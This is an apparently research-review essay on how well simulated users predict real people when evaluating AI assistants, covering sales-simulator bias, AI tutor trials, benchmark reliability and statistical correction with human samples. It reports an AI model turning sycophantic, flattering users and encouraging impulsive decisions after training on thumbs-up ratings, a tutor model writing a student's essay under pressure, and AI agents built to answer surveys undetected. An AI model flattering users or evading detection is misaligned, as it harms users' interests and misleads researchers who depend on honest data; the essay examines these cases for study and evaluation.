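The simulated non-buyers resisted about half as often as the real ones and considered the offer almost twice as often. Both groups reached the deciding stage equally often (4.3%). So the simulator made uninterested people look like possible customers, but it didn't produce false purchases. The results were nearly the same when a DeepSeek model played the parent.

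Chen writes that the simulator reproduces buyers almost exactly, but the average bias of +0.09 for buyers comes from errors that partly cancel. The bias was +0.20 early in the conversation and +0.28 halfway through. Near the end it was -0.20, because the simulated parents were less committed than people who were about to pay.

### Permission to lose interest

Chen tried to reduce the bias by telling the simulated parent that it may be uninterested, stall or get impatient. The average bias over all conversations fell from +0.24 to -0.04. For non-buyers it fell to +0.10, but for buyers it went from +0.09 to -0.19. Chen attributes this to the instruction making all the simulated parents less interested, when only some of them should have been. The gap between the two groups hardly changed (0.30 before and 0.29 after), and Chen concludes that prompting can't solve the problem.

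That conclusion is too strong, because even a perfect simulator would show a gap. Suppose that at some point in a conversation, half of all parents would reply "Busy" (stage 0) and half "How much?" (stage 3), and that 20% of the first group and 60% of the second later pay. A perfect simulator gives each reply half the time, so its average stage is 1.5. The real average is 2.25 among parents who later pay and 1.0 among those who don't. The simulator therefore has a bias of -0.75 for buyers and +0.50 for non-buyers, because it has no information about who will pay.

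The instructed simulator's errors have this same pattern. Buyers made up only 28% of the service's conversations, and with that mix the instructed simulator's average bias would be about +0.02, compared with +0.31 for the original simulator. The gap between buyers and non-buyers was also largest near the end of the conversation, where a real parent's reply reveals the most about whether they will pay. The instruction may therefore have fixed more than Chen acknowledges. Chen's results clearly show that the ordinary prompted simulator was too interested, but they leave open whether a better prompt could help.

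### How this distorts a test of a sales agent

Chen also sorted 595 of the replies by what the agent had just done. The table shows how often parents considered the offer afterwards:

| Agent's last message | Real parents | Simulated parents |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 3.5% | 4.7% |
| Sales pitch | 45.3% | 75.2% |
| Push to close the sale | 41.4% | 52.1% |

A developer might compare two versions of the agent, one that asks questions first and one that pitches early, by counting the parents who consider the offer. In simulation, three out of four pitches would seem to work, compared with fewer than half with real parents. The simulation hardly exaggerates the effect of questions, so its error would favour the version that pitches more. Training the agent against these simulated parents would also push it towards pitching more.

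This result doesn't depend on knowing who later paid, so the problem with the gap between buyers and non-buyers doesn't affect it. The real figure for all customers is probably below 45%, since buyers made up about half of Chen's sample and considered the offer more often. But customers who consider an offer may not pay, and Chen didn't test whether a more insistent agent would sell less. The table also covers only the original simulator, so it's unclear whether allowing simulated users to lose interest would correct their response to a pitch.

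The study is one author's work on one service, and nobody has repeated it elsewhere. Parents arranging a match for an adult child may refuse more indirectly than people buying shoes. A model assigned all the stages, and Chen hasn't yet checked them against human judgments. The gap between buyers and non-buyers was similar when a model from another company did the labelling, but both models could make the same mistake, such as reading "Busy" as a refusal when the parent was at work.

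Chen also tested only single replies, each following a real conversation. In a full simulation, one overly interested reply would lead the agent to continue its pitch, and the errors could build up. Every comparison was at a point where the real parent had answered, so the study couldn't test whether a simulated parent would stop replying, as many real customers do.

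## Trials that measure effects on the person

Researchers have to test or question people afterwards, preferably in a randomized trial, to find out whether a student learned algebra from a chatbot or whether someone felt lonelier after a month of talking to one. A company's logs don't show either outcome, unlike a purchase, which leaves a record that researchers can compare with a simulation.

If an AI tutor gives away answers or a chatbot claims to have feelings, the transcript shows it, so a simulated user may be able to bring out this behavior. The transcript doesn't show how the conversation affects a person's learning, skill, reliance on AI or mood. A developer can test a simulated student after the lesson, but the model may have known the answers already and, like DischargeBench's simulated patients, it can still read the conversation during the test.

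### Human-like chatbots

There is good evidence that simulated users can bring out a chatbot's human-like behaviour. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) defined 14 such behaviours, including expressing empathy, using "I" and claiming to have a body. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user in 960 conversations with each of four chatbots, and three models labelled the chatbots' replies. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half the instances first appeared after the opening exchange, so a single-question test would have missed them.

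The researchers then prompted one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to show these behaviours often and another to show them rarely. Simulated conversations confirmed that the two versions differed. Next, 1,101 people each talked to a randomly assigned version for 10 to 20 minutes. They rated how human-like it seemed on a five-point scale and described it in a short paragraph.

The ratings were consistent with the simulation, averaging 4 for the more human-like version and 3.25 for the other. If you picked one person at random from each group, the person who used the more human-like version would give the higher rating about 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

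The written descriptions barely differed. Ibrahim and colleagues used a language model to estimate how strongly each description treated the chatbot as a person, and report a statistically significant difference. But if their test covered all 1,101 participants, the figure equivalent to the 71% is about 52%, which could be due to chance.

The researchers also deliberately made the two versions very different. The experiment shows that simulation can detect a large difference in behaviour that people notice too, but not whether people would notice the much smaller differences between the four ordinary chatbots. The simulated users measured only the chatbot's behaviour, and the evidence about its effect on people came from the human participants.

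### Four trials of AI in teaching

Four trials reported in 2026 measured what students learned, and their results range from a clear benefit to apparent harm. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone. Teachers were to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks, or about 12 hours in total.

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use the practice website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. In those grades, pupils who were behind in maths used it in their daily remedial sessions, while the other grades continued with their usual mix of teaching and software.

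The other two trials took place at universities. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 30 instructors, who had 2,379 students in total, to teach with or without a GPT-4o tutor that drew on their course materials. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed their own AI tools for their classes.

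The table gives the effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely students' results are spread. The last column shows where an average student would rank from the bottom in a comparison group of 100, assuming results follow a bell curve.

| Trial | Measure | Effect | Average student moves from 50th to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Maths progress | +0.26 | 60th |
| Tennessee | Maths test, per school year | +0.06 to +0.08 | 52nd or 53rd |
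| One US university | Final course grade | -0.37 | 36th |
| 19 universities | Mostly supervised written exams | +0.32 | 63rd |

The negative result comes from comparing sections of the same course, and it is less certain than it appears in the table. Across all courses, the drop was 0.29 and was not statistically significant. With only 30 instructors, ordinary differences in teaching and grading could also have a large effect on the result. The result for 19 universities is imprecise too, with a plausible range from 0.06 to 0.59.

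### What students did with the tutors

Oreopoulos and Low found that 96% of the students in Tennessee sent Khanmigo at least one message, but few used it much. The typical student sent nothing on two-thirds of the days they practised, and wrote to it in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of the messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the others were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

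The gains were about what one would expect from Khan Academy without its AI tutor, Khanmigo, so the practice itself may have produced them. The trial can't show whether it did, because no group used Khan Academy with Khanmigo switched off and many pupils in the comparison grades also used practice software.

A simulated student normally starts by writing to the tutor, so a simulation can overstate the benefit to real students who often don't ask for help. Suppose that a new version of a tutor clears up a student's mistake 70% of the time when asked, compared with 60% for the old one (the numbers are invented). Simulated students who always ask would show an improvement of 10 percentage points. Students who ask after 17% of their mistakes would show an improvement of 1.7 points, which a school might never notice.

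A developer could instruct simulated students to ask for help less often, but would need human data to set the rate, because guessing is risky. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to the tutor after Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically in January 2026, although one might expect that to prompt more messages.

Younger children may use a tutor even less. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes two trials of an AI reading platform in elementary schools. Nearly half of the children who were supposed to use it on their own never did, even though they had time set aside for it. The rest averaged two to five minutes a week.

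At the university that Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied, the tutor seems to have changed what students did when they weren't using it. Participation in online course activities, such as quizzes and discussions, fell by 0.90 standard deviations. Students who used the tutor were also more likely than non-users in the same classes to say they asked their instructors fewer questions. A transcript of a helpful explanation might not show that the student had skipped the quiz.

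In the transcripts, about 74% of requests to this tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or test preparation, and under 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* reports that pupils in Sierra Leone worked on understanding the material in over 90% of conversations. The two studies' categories differ, and asking for an explanation can also be a way to understand something. Teachers in Sierra Leone built Gemini into their lessons, which may partly explain both how pupils used it and why they learned more.

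None of the four trials seems to have a simulated counterpart, so nobody knows how well simulated students would have predicted these results. Dou and colleagues predicted how people rated a maths tutor, not how much they learned from it. Of the trials covered here that measure effects on people, only Bean and colleagues' medical-advice trial has a simulated version to compare with the human results.

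### Good teaching and learning gains

Simulated students would be more useful if good teaching behaviour in a transcript reliably led to learning. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) measured both in a study with 2,383 people. The participants took a 27-question test based on the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants. They then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos. Afterwards, they took a second test.

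People with an AI tutor improved by about 6 percentage points more than people who watched videos, which amounts to 1.5 to 2 more correct answers. The AI-tutored group did about as well as people with a human tutor. The comparison with videos doesn't show how much of the gain came from the tutor, since practising without one might also have helped.

The researchers also had experts compare the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems. A program checked the conversations for six teaching behaviours, such as asking students to explain their reasoning. The tutors differed clearly on these measures, but some that did poorly still produced learning gains similar to those from human tutors.

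So a developer who picked the tutor with the best transcripts might not get the one that teaches most. But the study doesn't show that teaching behaviour is unimportant, because it had only around 165 sessions per AI tutor. By a rough calculation, two tutors would have to differ by about 3.5 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, which is more than half the gain over watching videos.

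Reply speed may also matter. The AI tutors' typical reply times ranged from 1.9 to 31 seconds, and students sent fewer messages to the slower ones. In the maths sessions, faster replies correlated with more messages, more messages with more correct practice, and more correct practice with larger gains. These correlations don't establish that speed improves learning, but if it does, a test with simulated students would probably miss the effect because they don't get bored waiting.

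### Laboratory skills and loneliness

A trial can also show that people who know what to do may still be unable to do it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices attempt biology tasks in a real laboratory, with or without help from AI models. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

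These percentages correspond to four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. A simulated novice could show what instructions the AI gives, but a person still has to carry them out by hand.

Effects on mood may take weeks to appear. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial that researchers at OpenAI and MIT ran with 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text or with one of two voices, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They then measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

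Participants who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But people chose how much to use it beyond a short daily minimum, so heavier use may have made people lonelier, or lonelier people may have used it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to have personal conversations, which led to slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones.

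A simulated user playing a lonely person could show whether the chatbot encourages them to call a friend, but not whether a real person makes the call or how they feel a month later. Neither of these trials seems to have had a simulated counterpart.

### ImpactBench

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) attempts to study effects on people through simulation. It turns 26 existing and newly submitted benchmarks into 809 yes-or-no tests of behaviour. The tests check for either helpful behaviour, such as encouraging a student to reason independently, or harmful behaviour, such as doing the student's work.

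Each test has three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user for up to six turns and pushes the assistant at set points, for example by rejecting its advice or mentioning a deadline. Another model then decides whether the behaviour occurred. Testing ten assistants this way produced 48,540 conversations. The assistants showed the helpful behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%.

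In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the whole essay. A test with a single request might have missed this. But the results don't show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because the simulated users were trying to provoke failures.

Ten experts from the project reviewed 86 conversations and rated the simulated user somewhat or very realistic in 81% of them. Nineteen outside experts reviewed conversations for 18 of the 809 tests. When asked whether the conversations properly tested the intended behaviour, they answered yes in 20 of 33 assessments and no in three, and were unsure in ten.

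The model's verdict matched the majority verdict of outside experts 83.3% of the time. This figure covers only four tests with nine conversations each, so it appears to mean 30 of 36 conversations. The experts often disagreed with each other, with two experts giving the same verdict between 44% and 73% of the time, depending on the test.

All these checks concern the conversations and the verdicts on them. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that they measure "behavioral proxies for human impact, not downstream outcomes", and that passing a test doesn't show that users learn more or become less dependent. For example, Khanmigo's developers designed it to ask guiding questions and withhold answers, which would count in its favour on ImpactBench, but most students in Tennessee seldom wrote to it.

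Researchers could run an experiment like Ibrahim and colleagues' to test whether an assistant's behavior in simulation predicts its effect on students. They would prompt one version of the assistant to guide students and another to do their work, and confirm with simulated students that the two behave differently. They would then randomly assign real students to one version for a few weeks and test the students afterward without AI.

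## How reliable the human studies are

When a simulated user's results differ from those of a human study, the human study may be wrong. People rate the same assistant differently, paid participants may not resemble customers, and some of them may have a chatbot do the work. It is therefore fairer to judge a simulated user against how well people predict one another (the human ceiling) than against a perfect score.

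### How much people disagree

SimulatorArena includes 186 pairs of people who wrote on the same topic with the same assistant. Dou and colleagues report that the two people rated the interaction differently in 78.5% of the pairs, and by more than one point on the ten-point scale in 41.9%. For maths tutoring, with only 34 pairs, the figures were 85.3% and 55.9%.

Only part of this disagreement is due to chance. Two people who choose the same topic still want different documents, and the assistant may do better with one person than with the other.

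If the differences within pairs follow a bell curve, these percentages imply that a single rating has a standard deviation of roughly 1.3 points for writing and 1.8 points for tutoring, measured around the average for that assistant and topic. Under the same assumption, 79% of writing pairs would differ at all, which is close to the actual figure.

With that much noise and 51 writing conversations each, seven equally good assistants would typically be about 0.5 points apart, from highest to lowest score, by chance. SimulatorArena's top seven were only 0.37 points apart, so if a simulated user ranks them in a different order, that is not evidence that the simulated user is wrong.

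### How noise limits a correlation

Suppose that the assistant and the task account for 25% of the variation in people's ratings, and that everything else is personal taste or luck. Two people's ratings of the same assistant on the same task would then have a correlation of 0.25. A simulator that knew the exact average rating for every assistant and task would do better, because its predictions would contain no luck of their own. But if $R$ is the predictable share of the variation, its correlation with single ratings could be no higher than

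$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{R} = \sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$$

By the rough estimate above, 25% is about right for SimulatorArena's tutoring ratings. The best simulated users' correlation with single ratings was just under 0.4, which looks fairly good against the estimated limit of 0.5, though poor against 1. The true limit was probably somewhat higher, because the researchers had adjusted for harsh and generous raters and the profiles contained information about each participant.

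Averaging over groups of 16 conversations raises $R$ to about 0.84 and the highest possible correlation to about 0.92. A second group of 16 people would be expected to reach a correlation of 0.84, so the published 0.77 for simulated users isn't far below the human ceiling, though it comes from the best of eight profiles. To measure that ceiling directly, researchers need a second group of people, as Zhou and colleagues had on τ-bench.

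Survey researchers sometimes check reliability by asking the same person the same questions twice. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Park and colleagues built simulated versions of 1,000 people from long interviews. The simulated versions reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. The 85% is a ratio, so if people repeated 80% of their own answers (an invented figure), the simulated versions would have matched 68% of the original answers.

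Many human evaluations are too small for any of these calculations. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 papers from language-technology conferences in which people judged long texts written by AI. Among the papers that gave the number of judges, the median was three. Only 9% of the papers reported statistical measures such as confidence in the results, and no research team had calculated in advance how many judgments it needed. About half of the papers with more than one judge reported how well the judges agreed.

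Tests of simulated users can be just as small. *VISTA* (2026), which presents a toolkit for building simulated users, had two graduate students judge whether the simulated messages were realistic. Their agreement was 0.45, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A developer can't use judgments like these to choose between two simulators of similar quality.

### What a simulated user inherits from its participants

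Dou and colleagues recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and accepted only workers with at least 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of 98% or more. The people who acted as students in their tutoring study were therefore experienced online workers earning about $20 an hour, and none of them were preparing for an exam.

Participants whose pay depends on approval probably read instructions more carefully than customers do and are less likely to give up halfway. A profile-based or fine-tuned simulated user copies these habits, as would one trained on *ConvApparel*. A prompted simulated user hasn't learned from the participants, but researchers who keep the prompt that agrees best with them are selecting for the same habits. In both cases, high agreement shows that the simulated user can replace paid participants, but developers also need to know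 whether it behaves like their customers.

Assigned goals have a similar effect because, as Chen argued, people in a role-play study can't decide that they don't want something. Single sessions are also limiting because real users learn an assistant's quirks, come to rely on it or get tired of it over time. A simulated user that matches SimulatorArena's conversations has been shown to match people only in their first sessions.

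A small human sample makes the measured agreement between simulated and human users uncertain, but doesn't push it in a particular direction. It therefore doesn't bias the simulated user, unless researchers try many versions and keep the one that happens to fit the sample best.

### Participants who use chatbots

The most direct evidence on chatbot use comes from donated ChatGPT histories. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the histories of 408 weekly ChatGPT users with their 712,930 submissions to studies on Prolific. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of the submissions. Although 68% of the participants had used it for at least one submission, 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

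The true rate could be higher, because most of these people also used other chatbots that the researchers couldn't see, or lower, because people who rarely use ChatGPT weren't included. Researchers running studies seldom notice AI-assisted submissions, or at least seldom act on them. They approved 99.6% for payment, including all 60 that had a payment decision and were known to break a rule against AI.

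Studies that ask for written answers find higher rates. Asher, Gold and colleagues, in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026), recorded the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025. About 9% submitted text that they could not have typed themselves in the survey. In the researchers' simulations, undetected cheating at this level can shrink a measured effect by 10% and increase the number of participants needed by up to 30%.

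The choice of platform seems to matter most. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave the same five-minute survey to about 50 people on each of two platforms in the summer of 2025. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk of using chatbots. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected chatbot users across the main surveys chose a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci. Only one of the other participants did.

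The Mechanical Turk figure may not apply to all Mechanical Turk workers, since 41% of that sample had closely related internet addresses and could have been working together. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin asked 50 people not to use AI and suspected none of them of using it. The difference from 8% could be due to chance, but the request is easy to make.

Contamination of this kind could make simulated users look better than they are. If a participant has ChatGPT write their messages to the assistant, the "human" conversation is partly simulated and therefore easier for a language model to match. SimulatorArena's participants came from Mechanical Turk, but they probably wrote most of their own messages, which averaged 16 words in tutoring and 33 in writing, while those from GPT-4o without a profile averaged 90 and 124. Dou and colleagues also checked the work in batches and removed about 6% of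 workers for poor quality.

### Automated respondents

Some survey respondents may not be people. Westwood built an AI agent that could answer surveys while avoiding detection (*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, 2025). Rothschild, Barari and colleagues object that an agent that passes one survey would still have to maintain a credible account on a platform that tracks its members over time (*Reply to Westwood*, 2026).

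Measured rates of automated responses differ widely. Andrew Gordon of Prolific and colleagues tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026). They detected automation in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. But *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) reports that 6% to 41% of participants failed tests designed to detect AI, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

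Gordon's figures call for some caution because Prolific paid for the study and sells access to participants. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Westwood also objected that outsiders can't examine the company's detection tool. In a trial, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people, but the agents weren't necessarily built to avoid detection. The higher figures could include people who pasted in chatbot answers as well as fully automated respondents.

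The responses that Gordon and colleagues flagged were mostly inconsistent and careless, like those of the simple survey bots that existed long before ChatGPT. When the researchers had AI chatbots take the survey, the chatbots did better than people on nearly all the quality measures. Screening out careless answers would therefore remove the simple bots and some tired people, but keep the chatbots. The researchers also found that differences in quality between human participants on different platforms mattered several times more than either agents or chatbot help.

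### When users liked the wrong version

Live tests avoid paid participants and assigned goals, but they can measure the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

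Before its release, the update did well on most of OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are tests on prepared data, and the users who tried it in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

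A larger A/B test of the same kind would probably have given the same wrong answer with more statistical confidence, because noise wasn't the problem. The test relied on signals such as thumbs-up ratings and usage, and people can enjoy flattery that is bad for them. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used to train the update, and thinks this may have contributed to the sycophancy. If so, the company was partly checking the model with the same signal that had helped cause the fault.

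A simulated user designed to predict thumbs-up ratings would have made the same mistake. Having a simulated user present a terrible business plan, then checking whether the model praised it, might have caught the problem, since flattery is visible in a transcript. But someone first has to think of testing for flattery, and in this case people noticed that something was wrong while using the model freely.

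OpenAI has since said that it will give such testers more weight and will block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. This seems sensible, but one episode can't show how often testers have a bad feeling about a model that turns out to be fine.

### Repeatability and bias

Human studies are hard to repeat because the participants change each time. Dou and colleagues give this as a reason to use simulated users, as do Zhou, Hsu and colleagues. A developer can run the same simulated users on every new version, thousands of times if necessary, so random variation will no longer hide a difference of two points.

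But repeating a test removes only random error. A bias, such as a simulated customer who is always too patient, stays the same however many conversations the developer runs. For a success rate $p$ measured over $n$ separate conversations with a bias of $b$, the typical error is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose that an agent succeeds with 60% of customers but with 70% of simulated users (the numbers are invented):

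| Test | Bias | Conversations | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 10 points | 100 | 11.0 points |
| Simulated users | 10 points | 10,000 | 10.0 points |
| Representative customers | none | 24 | 10.0 points |
| Representative customers | none | 100 | 4.9 points |
| Paid participants | 5 points | 100 | 7.0 points |

In this example, 10,000 simulated conversations are no more accurate than 24 conversations with representative customers. They are also more misleading, because the usual margin of error would be about one point either way, and that range would not include the true rate. Paid participants have a bias too, so adding more of them eventually stops improving a human study, but it would still be the better test here.

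Simulation also has random error. *Calibrating the Instrument* (2026) gave a DeepSeek model the same profile repeatedly and found that its answers on a ten-point scale varied with a standard deviation of about 0.77. Developers can average out this variation at low cost, as long as they keep the same model and prompt.

Repeatability is most useful for comparing two versions, because a bias that affects both equally cancels out. It doesn't help when the bias favours one of them. When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues introduced this kind of bias by telling simulated users to excuse one agent's errors, the agents' scores and ranks changed. The quality measures from VISTA and another project, SWE-Together, did not detect it, and neither had SimulatorArena's. Simulated users told to approve broken work even received better combined scores.

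A simulated user might favour agents built on the same model without being told to, as some language models do when they judge text. Dou and colleagues found no sign of this in the five models they considered as raters, but they didn't test whether a simulated user is easier on an assistant that writes the way it does. If it is, repeating the comparison will produce the same winner every time.

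## Correcting simulated results with a smaller human sample

A simulated user's bias does much less harm once the developer has measured it. If people attempt some of the tasks that simulated users attempted, the developer can measure the difference between the two sets of results and use it to adjust the remaining simulated results. The adjusted estimate is right on average even if the simulated user imitates people poorly, and it can be more precise than an estimate from the human results alone.

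### Two ways to use human data

Hullman and colleagues, writing about experiments in behavioural science, contrast two approaches. In the first, researchers compare a simulator with people on some tasks, decide that the match is close enough, and then use the simulator alone on related tasks. In the second, called statistical calibration, they include some human results in every estimate and use them to correct the simulated ones, so they never have to decide whether the simulator is good enough.

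Hullman and colleagues consider the first approach unsuitable for confirming a hypothesis, because small errors matter if they follow a pattern. In their example, a model predicts slightly too large donations from supporters of one political party and slightly too small ones from everyone else. The errors average zero, but the estimated difference between the groups is wrong. A developer comparing two versions of a chatbot has the same problem if the simulated user rates one slightly too high and the other slightly too low. Hullman and colleagues also cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled 90% of items correctly, yet the resulting 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

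Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, reach a similar conclusion for economics. They prove that a model can safely replace human measurements in every analysis only if it makes no measurement errors. Knowing that the errors are small isn't enough, because they may still correlate with whatever the researcher is studying. A simulator that fails this demanding standard may still give the right answer in a particular test, but the developer can't tell whether it has without human data.

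Their solution is to collect human measurements for a small random sample and use them to correct the rest. They tested this on 10,000 bills from the US Congress that trained people had already sorted by topic. In each trial, they took 5,000 bills, labelled them with a language model, and used the human labels for only 250. The uncorrected results were often badly biased, unlike the corrected results, which were also more accurate than results from the 250 human labels alone. Using 125 human labels gave similar results.

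A bill's topic is easier to predict than a customer's behaviour, so a developer shouldn't expect to save as much. Ludwig and colleagues apply the same reasoning to simulated subjects, though, and conclude that simulated subjects can amplify a human sample but not fully replace it.

Correction also makes it harder to get a good result by choosing a favorable simulator. When Ludwig and colleagues changed only the model or the prompt, some uncorrected estimates went from positive to negative. After correction, every model and prompt gives an estimate of the same human quantity, so a lenient simulated user no longer raises the score. However, a developer who tries twenty prompts and reports the highest corrected score still benefits from chance.

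### How the correction works

Suppose that 10,000 simulated users each bring a different task to an agent, which completes 78% of the tasks (the numbers in this example are invented). The margin of error is only about 0.8 percentage points either way, but it doesn't account for bias in the simulated users, which more conversations wouldn't remove.

Let $Y$ be the result of a task with a person (1 for success, 0 for failure) and $F$ the result of the same task with a simulated user. The average that the developer wants, $E[Y]$, is

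$$E[Y] = E[F] + E[Y-F]$$

The developer can estimate $E[F]$ very precisely because simulated conversations are cheap. Estimating $E[Y-F]$, the average difference between people and simulated users, requires matched tasks, which both a person and a simulated user attempt. With $N$ simulated conversations and $n$ matched tasks, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde F_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - F_i)$$

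where $\tilde F_j$ is the result of the $j$th conversation in the large simulated run. This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced for combining a small set of real measurements with many machine predictions. The method makes no assumption about how accurate the predictions are.

The developer now picks 300 tasks at random and has people attempt them:

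| Users | Tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 10,000 | 78% |
| Simulated, matched tasks | 300 | 77% |
| People, matched tasks | 300 | 64% |

The corrected estimate is 78 + (64 − 77) = 65%. It is one point higher than the human result because simulated users scored 77% on the 300 matched tasks and 78% on the full set, which suggests that the 300 happened to be a little harder than average. The large simulated run is therefore useful for checking how typical the human sample's tasks were.

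In this simple form, the correction can make an estimate less precise if results with people and with simulated users are only weakly correlated. The 300 people alone give a margin of error of about 5.4 points. The correction reduces it to about 5.2 points if the correlation is 0.5, but increases it to about 6.1 points if the correlation is 0.3. In the second case, the developer would do better to use only the human results, because the simulation adds more noise than it removes.

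### How many people a simulation is worth

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the simulated results a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\bar F_{\text{all}} - \bar F_{\text{matched}})$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the average with people, and the other two terms are the simulated averages over all tasks and over the matched ones. A weight of 1 gives the simple correction, and a weight of 0 leaves only the human average. The estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, since the two simulated averages differ only by chance.

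To find the best weight, write $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_F$ for the standard deviations of the human and simulated results, and $r$ for the correlation between them on single tasks. If the number of simulated conversations is unlimited, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2 - 2\lambda r\sigma_Y\sigma_F + \lambda^2\sigma_F^2}{n}$$

This is smallest when $\lambda = r\sigma_Y/\sigma_F$, which gives

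$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2(1-r^2)}{n}$$

With people alone, the variance is $\sigma_Y^2/n$, so $n$ people plus unlimited simulation are as informative as $n/(1-r^2)$ people, which is the effective sample size.

| Correlation on single conversations | Effective sample size | 300 people count as | People needed to match 300 without simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1n | 330 | 273 |
| 0.5 | 1.3n | 400 | 225 |
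| 0.7 | 2.0n | 588 | 153 |
| 0.9 | 5.3n | 1,579 | 57 |

In the example, a correlation of 0.5 gives a weight of about 0.55, an estimate of 64.6% and a margin of error of 4.7 points. The 10,000 simulated conversations reduce the margin of error about as much as adding nearly 100 people to the human sample would.

The more closely simulated results correlate with human results, the smaller the human sample can be. The size of the bias has no direct effect. A simulated user that rates every conversation exactly two points too high correlates perfectly with people, so a small human sample is enough to correct it. One that gets the average right but doesn't predict which tasks will fail leaves the required human sample just as large, so a low calibration error doesn't guarantee a smaller one.

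For pass-or-fail results, though, a large bias limits the correlation. If the agent succeeds on 77% of tasks with simulated users and 64% with people, some tasks must have different results, and the correlation can't exceed about 0.73. With that bias, even the best possible simulated user would make an estimate from 300 people only as precise as one from about 640 people without simulation.

A developer can often raise the correlation by running the simulated user several times on each task and averaging the results. Suppose the assistant and the task account for 25% of the variation in both human and simulated ratings, as the earlier rough estimate suggested for people's ratings of maths tutors. If the simulated user is otherwise perfect, one run per task gives a correlation of 0.25, ten runs give 0.44, and unlimited runs give 0.5. The 300 people would then count as 320, 371 and 400 people,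 respectively. The developer has to average the same number of runs for the matched tasks as for the others.

### Savings in practice

The correlation in the formula has to come from single conversations. SimulatorArena's 0.77 for tutoring is a correlation between group averages, and using it would make 300 people seem to count as 737. The correlation for single tutoring conversations was at most 0.37, which gives about 348. Even that is probably too high for testing one assistant, because part of the correlation comes from differences between the nine assistants in the study.

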